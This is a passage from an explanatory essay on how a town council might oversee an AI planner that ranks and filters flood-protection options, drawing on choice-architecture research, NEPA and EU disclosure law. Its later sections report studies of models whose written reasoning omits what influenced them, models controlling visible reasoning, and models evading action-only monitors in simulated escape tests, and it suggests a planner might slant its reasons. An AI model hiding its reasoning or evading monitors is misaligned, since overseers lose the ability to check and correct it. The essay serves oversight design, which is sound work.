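Customers might have assumed that the top hotels were better, or they might have found it tiring to read further. Ursu separated these explanations using an advertisement that sometimes took fifth place and pushed the fifth hotel down to sixth. It was still the fifth hotel listed, so customers had no reason to think less of it, but its click rate was about two percentage points lower. This suggests that order matters because reading takes effort. The data include only searches in which somebody clicked on at least one hotel, so they leave out the least interested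 customers.

If the same holds for flood plans, order affects which plans the councillors study, but not how much they like a plan once they have studied it. With four plans, the chair can therefore remove most of the effect by giving each an hour of the council's time. That would be impossible with 400 plans, and a random order would leave it to chance which ones anybody read.

### When an AI agent chooses

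The council might let an AI assistant read the plans and pick one. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study, tested AI agents that ordered restaurant meals or hired contractors for imaginary customers in a simulated market. When a search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, picked the third one listed 57 per cent of the time for meals and 67 per cent for contractors.

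Order had a much larger effect when businesses sent offers one after another. The agents took the first offer between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers more than the others, took the first contractor's offer 60 per cent of the time and the third contractor's only 13 per cent. An agent loses nothing by accepting the first of several equally good offers, but this habit would make it miss a better one that arrived later.

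These models are about a year old, and newer ones may be more likely to wait for other options before choosing. Still, the contrast between the two tests suggests that the council should hold all the plans until the deadline and then give them to the assistant together. Shuffling the list does little good if the assistant has already chosen the first plan it received.

### Evidence without a verdict

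In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Tim Miller criticized AI systems that recommend an answer and then defend it. He proposed "evaluative AI", in which a person decides which options to consider and the system supplies evidence for and against each, without recommending one. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes such a tool for photographs of skin. A user can pick any of several diagnoses and see which features of the image count for and against it. In the flooded town, a councillor could ask about the upstream fields and learn how much water they hold and how much compensation the farmers would want. But she would have to think of the fields first, so the method depends on somebody else to supply the options she misses.

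Experiments have had mixed results on whether people decide more accurately when an AI's recommendation is withheld or delayed. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before they saw the AI's advice, for example by having them decide first. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when a recommendation and explanation appeared immediately, but they liked the most effective designs least. In 2022 Gajos and Lena Mamykina reported three experiments on nutrition choices. People made better decisions with the AI's help than alone, whether they got a recommendation with an explanation or only the explanation.

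*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) cites an experiment in which evidence without a recommendation improved decisions and took no extra time. Its own experiment also included a group with no AI and a group that got both recommendations and evidence. It found no significant improvement, and people made little use of the evidence. A council that removes the recommendation can't assume its members will read the evidence provided instead.

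Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. Some participants had no help. Others got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some of them also got explanations or tools for exploring the alternatives. A final group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

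Recommendations did lower the amount of evidence people needed before they said that a theme was present, and people who knew more about such puzzles were just as susceptible. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, because it changes which mistakes people make without changing how many. But the group without help was very cautious. On a scale where 0 means no leaning towards either answer, its threshold was about 1.16, and recommendations lowered it by only 0.19 to 0.34. People therefore moved closer to neutral, and whether that is harmful depends on which mistake is worse. The group with evidence alone had a threshold close to that of the group without help, but it was also only 0.10 above that of the group with plain recommendations, a difference that could be due to chance.

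There is better evidence that withholding recommendations helps people learn. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people who saw a recommendation learned nothing about nutrition, even if they had made their own choice first, while those who saw only the explanation did learn. In Benk and Miller's study, every group became better at spotting themes, but the group given evidence without a recommendation improved most. Learning matters to a council that will have to judge another plan in five years, perhaps from a planner with a different bias.

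People need more time and effort to decide without a recommendation. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. The extra time hardly matters for one flood plan, but it would matter for a council officer who settles 200 small repairs a month.

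The council can also delay the recommendation instead of suppressing it. The planner would seal its advice in an envelope, members would write down a provisional vote, and the chair would then open the envelope. If the advice contains important information, members can still change their minds. Judging by Gajos and Mamykina's results, though, they would probably learn less than if they never saw the recommendation.

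### When removing options helps

Eleni Straitouri and her colleagues tested a more forceful kind of help, in which people have to choose from options an AI has narrowed down. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), 2,751 people identified what was in photographs, and an AI gave them a short list of possible answers for each one. Some had to pick from the list, while others could choose something else if they thought the list was wrong. Those who had to pick from the list were more accurate.

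The designers use photographs whose contents are already known to set a cut-off, so that the short list includes the right answer in, say, 95 per cent of cases. Someone who must choose from the short list will be wrong in the other 5 per cent, but her choice is easier in the rest. If she is right 70 per cent of the time with the full list and 85 per cent of the time with a short list that includes the answer, using the short list raises her overall accuracy to about 81 per cent. Letting her choose an answer outside the short list helps only if she can tell when the right answer is missing from it.

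*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended this to a series of decisions. In the experiment, 1,600 people played a game in which they had to contain a wildfire by choosing which burning map tile to deal with next. An AI scored every possible move and blocked those that scored too far below the best. Players with this help did about 30 per cent better than players without it. They also beat the AI playing alone by more than 2 per cent, although the AI was much better than unaided players.

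A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how far below the AI's top-rated move the player's move could fall. At 0, she could make almost no move except the top-rated one, and at 1 she could make any move. Straitouri and colleagues found the best setting by trying different values and comparing the players' scores.

Both experiments had a correct answer or an undisputed score, so the researchers could check whether narrowing helped. The council has no such score for its flood plans. Suppose the planner rates the wall 0.9 and the fields 0.6 because it gives little weight to cost, and it blocks any plan rated more than 0.2 below the best. It would then remove the fields before the council could discuss whether cost deserves more weight. Narrowing would be safer after the council has chosen a plan. If the council adopts the wall with pumps, and 400 pump models meet the specification, an AI could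 cut them to the five that move the most water per dollar.

### What a long unranked list costs

Choice overload is psychologists' term for people choosing worse, or failing to choose, because they have too many options. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, although the results varied widely. In 2015 Alexander Chernev and colleagues found that overload is more likely when the options are complicated, the choice is difficult and people are unsure what they want. All three conditions apply to flood plans, so a long list may overload the council even though long lists often don't overload shoppers.

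AI agents that choose for people also have trouble with long lists. In *Magentic Marketplace*, the agents did worse for their customers when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three. In one market, the customers' total benefit (what their purchases were worth to them minus the price) fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Giving an assistant an unranked list therefore doesn't guarantee that it will compare all the options.

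A council with too little time to read can also lose the benefits of competition. It is guaranteed a plan at least as good as the second-best planner's best only if it reads every submission. Hajiaghayi and colleagues also analyse a chooser who can examine only B of n submissions, chosen at random. The guarantee is then a plan at least as good as the best from the planner ranked n − B + 2. With ten planners and time to read three submissions, that is the ninth-best planner. The formula matches the unluckiest draw, in which the council reads the submissions of the three weakest planners, the second-best of whom ranks ninth overall.

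If each of the ten planners has ten plans, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the guarantee averages about 0.98 when the council reads everything and 0.83 when it reads three submissions at random. If the council instead picks three planners at random beforehand, invites only those and reads everything they send, the guarantee averages 0.92. A council that refuses to rank submissions should therefore invite only as many as it has time to read.

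A good ranking can save much of this effort. Ursu used the Expedia data to estimate what customers value, and simulated a ranking based on those estimates. It nearly doubled the benefit to customers compared with Expedia's own ranking, and at least 40 per cent of the gain came from less searching. Rankings can also improve the options themselves. Eisfeld finds that Expedia's algorithm tends to place a hotel lower when its price is higher, which gives hotels a reason to charge less. In a simulation, prices were 1.89 euros lower on average than with a random order.

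Withholding therefore suits the choice between the wall, the fields and the buyout. The council can study every plan, and its members disagree about what matters, so any ranking by the planner would settle part of that disagreement for them. Everybody wants the same thing from the 400 pumps, and nobody can read all the specifications, so a ranking saves a lot of work and imposes very little. Many decisions fall between these cases, such as choosing among 60 possible sites for a new embankment when residents disagree about which land to give up.

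### Rankings by the council's own criteria

The council could set the criteria itself and let software sort the embankment sites. The same method works on a small scale with the flood plans. Suppose independent engineers score the wall 8 out of 10 for safety and 4 for cost, and the fields 6 for safety and 9 for cost. Both plans get 9 for keeping neighbours together. The wall leads by two points on safety but trails by five on cost, so it wins only if the council weights safety more than two and a half times as heavily as cost. The council can now debate that number directly, whereas a ranking from the planner would have hidden it inside a total.

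Each member could also enter their own weights. If the fields come first for seven members out of eight, the council learns that their disagreements hardly affect this choice. If the result splits four to four, the council knows which weights to discuss. Members should choose their weights before they see the scores, because otherwise they can pick weights that make their favourite win.

It is less clear whether the planners should know the weights. Publishing them gives planners a reason to serve the council's priorities, just as Expedia's ranking gives hotels a reason to cut prices. But it also encourages planners to write plans that score well without being good. The council could publish the weights for things it can check easily, such as price, and keep the rest secret until the planners have submitted their plans.

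Control over the criteria takes effort as well. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* reports randomized experiments with a hotel search engine. People who could adjust a personalized ranking themselves clicked on more hotels but were less likely to book one than people whose ranking the system personalized for them. Fewer bookings are bad for the search engine but not necessarily for travellers, who may have avoided hotels that didn't suit them. Council members might keep adjusting weights and never vote, so the council still needs a date for the decision.

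### How a withheld ranking comes back

A planner can obey every rule against rankings and still make its preference obvious. It might call the wall "proven protection" and the fields "an experimental loss of farmland", or describe the wall in six pages with drawings and the fields in one. Its choice of scoring criteria can also favor one option. If three of its five criteria measure height in different ways, the wall will look best because height is counted three times.

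The council can limit this by setting the headings, length and criteria itself, and by having someone other than the planner edit the descriptions. To test the result, the clerk could show the four plans to 40 residents before the debate and ask which one the planner prefers. If the descriptions don't reveal the preference, about ten residents should pick the right plan by chance. If 25 do, the descriptions still contain a recommendation and need more editing. The test isn't perfect, because residents may guess that any AI planner would prefer a wall.

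Editing the descriptions can't restore a plan that the planner dropped before it wrote the list.

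## Disclosing what was filtered out

A language model can write 10,000 outline plans for the riverside district in an afternoon and present three to the council without mentioning the rest. Nobody would read all 10,000 if the council asked for them, so a filter record has to be short enough to use and still show what the model dropped.

### What goes into the record

For the flood plans, a filter record might have five parts, shown here with invented figures.

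| Part of the record | Entry for the flood plans |
|---|---|
| Options generated | 10,000, with a one-line description of each |
| Rule applied | Drop plans that use land outside the town (6,200), then plans that cost over 60 million dollars (3,300), then all but the three with the best scores (497) |
| Near misses | The ten plans with the next-best scores |
| Reasons | For land outside the town: "The owners would probably refuse" |
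| Random sample | 30 of the 9,997 discards |

A councillor who reads the rule can ask why the town couldn't pay a neighbouring farmer for the use of a field. The near misses help with smaller disagreements, because a slight change in the planner's scores would have put any of them on the list. They would not include the upstream fields, because the planner dropped all plans outside the town before scoring the rest. The random sample doesn't depend on the planner's rules or scores, so every discard has the same chance of appearing, including those the planner misjudged most badly.

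### How much thirty discards can reveal

If one kind of option makes up a share p of a large pile of discards, a random sample of n discards contains at least one of that kind with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the council samples thirty discards, it has a 79 per cent chance of seeing a kind that makes up 5 per cent of the pile. The chance falls to 26 per cent for a kind that makes up 1 per cent of the pile, and to 3 per cent for one that makes up 0.1 per cent.

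A sample with no field plans is therefore weak evidence that the planner dropped none. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, it shows only that such plans make up no more than about 9.5 per cent of the discards. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a kind of plan that makes up 1 per cent of the discards, the council would need to read 299 of them. For a kind that makes up 0.1 per cent, it would need to read almost 3,000.

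A planner can also hide an idea by writing many more of the other options. Ten versions of the fields scheme among 200 discards would probably turn up in a sample of thirty, but ten among 10,000 probably wouldn't. This can happen unintentionally, since models by default write many versions of the most common idea, as they did with metaphors about time. The council can avoid this by having the discards sorted into categories and reading one from each. Forty categories would take forty lines, and the fields scheme would be certain to appear if it had its own category. Somebody other than the planner should do the sorting, because the planner could file the fields scheme under "other land measures" and show a car park with better drains as the example from that category.

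The planner shouldn't draw the sample either. If a kind of option makes up 5 per cent of the discards, about one random sample in five will contain no example of it. The planner could hide the fields by redrawing until it got such a sample, which would take about five attempts. The town clerk can prevent this by collecting the full numbered list of discards first and then drawing the numbers in public.

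### Why silence should count against the planner

In theory, the council might not have to require a filter record. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who can prove how good their product is but may keep quiet. Suppose each planner's record would score from 0 to 100, every score is equally common, and the council can verify any record it sees. If the council assumed that silent planners were average, every planner above 50 would publish. The planners still silent would average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on until only the worst had nothing to gain by publishing. Nearly every planner would then disclose, and the council would be right to assume the worst about any who stayed silent.

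This chain breaks if some planners have nothing to publish, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose half of all planners keep no record. A planner with an embarrassing record can then stay silent and pass for one with no record. With the same scores as before, every planner with a record who scores below about 41 stays silent. The council can't tell the two groups apart, so it values each silent planner at about 41, which is the correct average for the groups combined. The council can prevent this by making a record a condition of taking part.

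People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) studied a game in which a sender chooses what private information to reveal and a receiver acts on what is revealed. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. They based how much they withheld on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told.

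A council gets very little feedback of this kind because it seldom finds out what a planner left off a list. It could get more by reviewing every option the planners discarded in last year's decisions and checking whether those that disclosed the least about their discards had also dropped the most good options.

### Missing branches and hidden evidence

If people noticed gaps in a list, the council could manage with less disclosure. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure, in this case a car not starting, into branches. Students estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch, including one for "all other problems". Some saw the full tree, while others saw a version without some of the main branches. The second group's estimates for "all other problems" should have been higher,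 to cover the missing causes.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that students' estimates rose much less than they should have. Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 per cent of failures under "other". Without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief, that share should have risen to 46.8 per cent, but students gave 14 per cent. Without those for the battery, fuel system and engine, it should have risen to 61.1 per cent, but students gave 22.7 per cent. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

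Slovic and colleagues describe professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive as the students, but by their figures the mechanics did a little better than that. With the starting system, ignition and mischief missing from the tree, the mechanics raised "other" from 6 to 21.5 per cent, when it should have been 44.1. That is about 40 per cent of the correct adjustment, compared with 16 per cent for students who saw the same tree. The comparison is rough because there were only 29 mechanics. Some people may also have moved a missing cause to a remaining branch, for example by counting a faulty starter as a battery problem. They would then have forgotten less than their answers suggest, but their estimates would still be wrong.

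A planner can omit dangers as well as plans. Slovic and colleagues quote Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people on flood plains treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they should worry about. They also mention that engineers overlooked a danger of dams and levees, which make floods rarer but can raise average yearly losses because people feel safe enough to build on the flood plain. The filter record should therefore also list the scenarios the planner dropped. The council would want to know if the planner tested the wall only against floods as high as the last one, and only with today's number of houses behind it.

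People can neglect missing evidence even when they know exactly why it is missing. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed every remaining number that agreed with the guess, adding others only if fewer than three agreed. For example, a participant might see 130, guess high, and then be shown 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130, but the two hidden ones must be below 100. Their expected value is 70 each, so the best estimate of the overall average is 110.

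Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules, but many still answered as if the hidden numbers didn't exist. Most participants either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or averaged only the ones they saw. Enke found that more complicated numbers made neglect worse, even when working out the hidden ones was no harder. A short on-screen reminder about the hidden numbers reduced neglect by about half, which suggests that many people had not thought of them.

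The council could easily copy this measure. The clerk could print "The planner dropped 9,997 other options" above the list of plans, and present the filter record before the costings, while members are still attentive. A reminder leaves about half the neglect in place, so it can't substitute for showing members some of the dropped options.

Experience elsewhere is another source of selected evidence. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found that people who learned from others' outcomes in an investment game strongly neglected selection, and that the bias was worse when those others were more sophisticated. A council that visits other towns to see how their flood walls have performed runs a similar risk, because it sees walls only where good engineers thought them worth building.

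### When disclosing a bias makes advice worse

A town might try a simpler kind of disclosure, such as a note that the planner's developer also sells flood barriers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that such notes can backfire. Their experiment, which Cain's doctoral dissertation describes in full, had 147 students. Some estimated the value of jars of coins seen for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate estimates. Others examined each jar closely and advised the estimators. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were accurate, and some if they were high. In one version, a note under the advice disclosed that the adviser benefited from high estimates.

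The jars were worth 18.16 dollars on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, no note | Adviser paid for high estimates, with note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The note led estimators to move about 2.50 dollars further from the advice, but advisers had raised their advice by 4 dollars. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount what they said, or because they felt free to mislead someone who had been warned. The average estimate in the last column is almost exactly right by accident, because students tended to undervalue coins. Individual estimates were further from the truth, and the fall in earnings narrowly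 missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Later experiments support part of this. Sunita Sah repeated a version of the study in which people estimated house prices. She again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose their conflict, though disclosure had little or no effect on how accurate the estimates were. When she combined these results with the original ones, the people receiving advice were financially worse off with disclosure. But *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it when they thought the norm was to look after themselves.

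Sometimes a warning has no effect on the reader. Maderer (2019) describes a study of a scientific journal's reviewers, whose judgements of papers didn't change when they learned of the authors' conflicts of interest.

A note about a planner's bias leaves the council to work out how much to discount the planner's advice, and in which respects. A filter record is more useful because it lists rejected plans that the council can ask about. The planner could still exaggerate its reasons for rejecting them. If the planner has learned from past votes that councils sometimes revive plans it rejected, it may describe the fields as "unproven" and "ruinous for nine farms". The record should therefore include the measurements behind each reason, so that the council can have someone check them.

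### Rejected alternatives in American law

US environmental rules required something close to a filter record for more than 40 years. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, makes federal agencies study the effects of major projects, and alternatives to them, before deciding. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, issued regulations requiring agencies to evaluate all reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. Agencies also had to explain briefly why they eliminated any alternatives from detailed study.

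Research on environmental review suggests that the analysis matters most when someone can use it against the agency. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, argued that environmental specialists inside an agency gained influence when outside groups could challenge its decisions. Anne Steinemann's *Improving alternatives for environmental impact assessment* (2001) was more critical, arguing that agencies often choose alternatives subjectively and define projects so narrowly that good alternatives are never analyzed. Neither work separates the effect of requiring agencies to explain why they eliminated alternatives from the effect of the rest of the review.

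The way a task is defined can rule out options without this showing in the record. In the 1990s, the city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply itself and a neighbouring water district. The Army Corps of Engineers defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, so it never seriously considered using two. In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that this broke the law. A planner could do the same to the riverside district by defining the task as "holding back the river at the town". It would then have no field plans to discard, so its record would look complete. The council should write the statement of purpose and include it in the record with the other rules.

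CEQ has since removed all of its regulations, following an order from President Trump. In its interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), it concluded that it may have no authority to bind other agencies. A final rule in January 2026 made the removal permanent. The Clark Group, an environmental consultancy, pointed out that month that agencies no longer share one set of procedures, and each has to amend its own or write new ones. NEPA itself still requires agencies to consider a reasonable range of feasible alternatives, and since 2023 it has also required them to analyse any environmental harm from doing nothing. But the Act doesn't explicitly require them to explain eliminated alternatives, so whether they must do so now depends largely on each agency's procedures.

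Courts have also become more deferential. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 8–0 to reverse a lower court's decision on the review of a proposed railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. The lower court had faulted the review for neglecting the effects of other projects that the railway might lead to. SCOTUSblog's summary lists the lower court's lack of deference as one of two errors. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion also covers eliminated alternatives, although the case was not about them. According to the ABA Journal, he wrote that courts should not micromanage how agencies assess effects and "feasible alternatives" if their choices "fall within a broad zone of reasonableness". The law firm Pillsbury reads the decision as limiting courts to confirming that the agency considered the relevant effects and feasible alternatives.

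An agency with weak reasons for dropping an alternative may now find them easier to defend. There is a practical argument for the deference, though. The railway review ran to 3,600 pages, and the appeals court still found it inadequate. Agencies that fear losing in court have a reason to write reviews that long, which almost nobody can use. A two-page record would be better for the town, provided that somebody has the time to read it and the authority to put an option back on the list.

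### Removals and rankings in European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies a similar duty to online platforms on a far larger scale. When a platform removes or demotes a user's post, it generally has to give that user a specific statement of reasons, including whether it used automation. All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements to a public database. Separately, platforms must explain the main criteria their recommendation systems use to rank content and why some count for more than others.

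Early compliance was patchy. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, beginning in September 2023. They found many inconsistencies between the records and the platforms' own transparency reports, most of all for X, and found that the database's format didn't fully suit what platforms had to report. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs found that X reported using no automation in its decisions, while most removals by other platforms involved it. Platforms may have improved since, but in December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for breaking other transparency duties under the Act, including one to give researchers access to public data.

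Researchers found these inconsistencies because they had a second source to compare with the database. A town with only the planner's filter record couldn't make such a comparison.

Under the Act, whoever wrote a filtered-out post also receives the reasons. That person has the strongest motive to dispute them and knows the post existed, while readers who never saw it don't know to object. The council could likewise notify anyone whom a dropped plan would have affected. A farmer told that the planner assumed he would refuse to flood his fields can reply that nobody asked him. Stated ranking criteria are less informative, because "protection, cost and feasibility" could describe almost any ranking of flood plans. The council also needs the weights.

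### What an AI planner leaves out of its record

Most of the people who wrote these laws expected a human office to filter the options, where there would be drafts and colleagues who remembered them. An AI planner may never generate the fields scheme, so there would be no draft to disclose. Its record could be complete and accurate, with 10,000 versions of walls, pumps and buyouts, and still not include the fields scheme. The council would then have to get the missing option from a rival planner, a human author or a critic whose job includes naming omissions.

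The reason a planner gives for dropping an option may also have little to do with why it dropped it, since a language model can always write a plausible explanation afterwards. The council can test a reason by changing the fact it depends on. If the planner wrote that the farmers would refuse, the clerk could tell it that they have agreed and run it again several times, since a single result might be chance. If the fields return to the list, the farmers' refusal was probably at least part of the reason. If they stay off and the planner now cites the cost, the first explanation was incomplete at best.

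Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can contain ideas that never reach the formal list of options. A model might write "could store water upstream, but that would flood farmland" and then leave the idea off its list. The council would learn about that option only from the written reasoning. But a model may not write down everything that influences it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only 25 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

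Those models are old, but newer ones may leave even less in writing. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A planner that can solve problems without visible reasoning could consider the fields and reject them without writing about either step. Control over visible reasoning matters if a developer trains planners on how councils respond to their records, because that would reward reasoning that reads well. So written reasoning is useful when it mentions a dropped option, but when it mentions none, the council shouldn't take that as evidence that the planner dropped nothing.

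### Records from the planner and logs from a separate system

The planner can write its own filter record, or a separate program can log everything that passes in and out of the planner. A self-written record is short, readable and organised by reason, but the planner decides what goes into it. A log includes every option the planner wrote down, with the time and the instructions it had received. If the planner can't edit the log, it can't remove an option later. But a log for 10,000 plans might run to thousands of pages, and it includes reasons only where the planner wrote them down.

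The town gets more from having both the log and the planner's record. If the log contains 10,000 options and the planner's record accounts for 9,940, the clerk should read the other 60 first. The random sample should also come from the log, since a sample from the planner's record would miss anything the planner left out. Trujillo and colleagues made a similar comparison of two sources with the European database, but both came from the platforms. The log should belong to the town or to a contractor with no interest in which plan wins.

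Logs also have limits. The UK institute also reported in December 2026 that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated test environments, more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. In its view, other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. So it would make sense for the town to store the planner's reasoning along with its outputs, even though the reasoning may be incomplete. A separate UK AISI report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, draws on 25 expert interviews and counts investigating incidents after they occur as part of oversight. For a flood wall, that could mean finding out in fifteen years why nobody had proposed anything else, when the planner that wrote the list is no longer available to question.

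The town can also have an ordinary program do the filtering instead of the planner. A model generates options, the log stores them, and the program applies rules the council has approved, such as a limit of 60 million dollars. The council then knows why each option was dropped without relying on a model's explanation. It can switch off the rule against using land outside the town and run the program again to see which plans come back.

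A program can't apply every rule, because some require judging whether a plan is practical or fair. If an AI model makes those judgments, the reasons it gives may again be unreliable. To test the model, the clerk could add ten plans of known quality to the 10,000, including a few that worked well in other towns, and check whether the model keeps the good ones and whether its record accounts for all ten. The model mustn't be able to tell the planted plans from the rest, so the clerk would have the generating model rewrite them in its own style. This tests only the filtering, so it wouldn't reveal that the generating model had never proposed a plan involving the fields.
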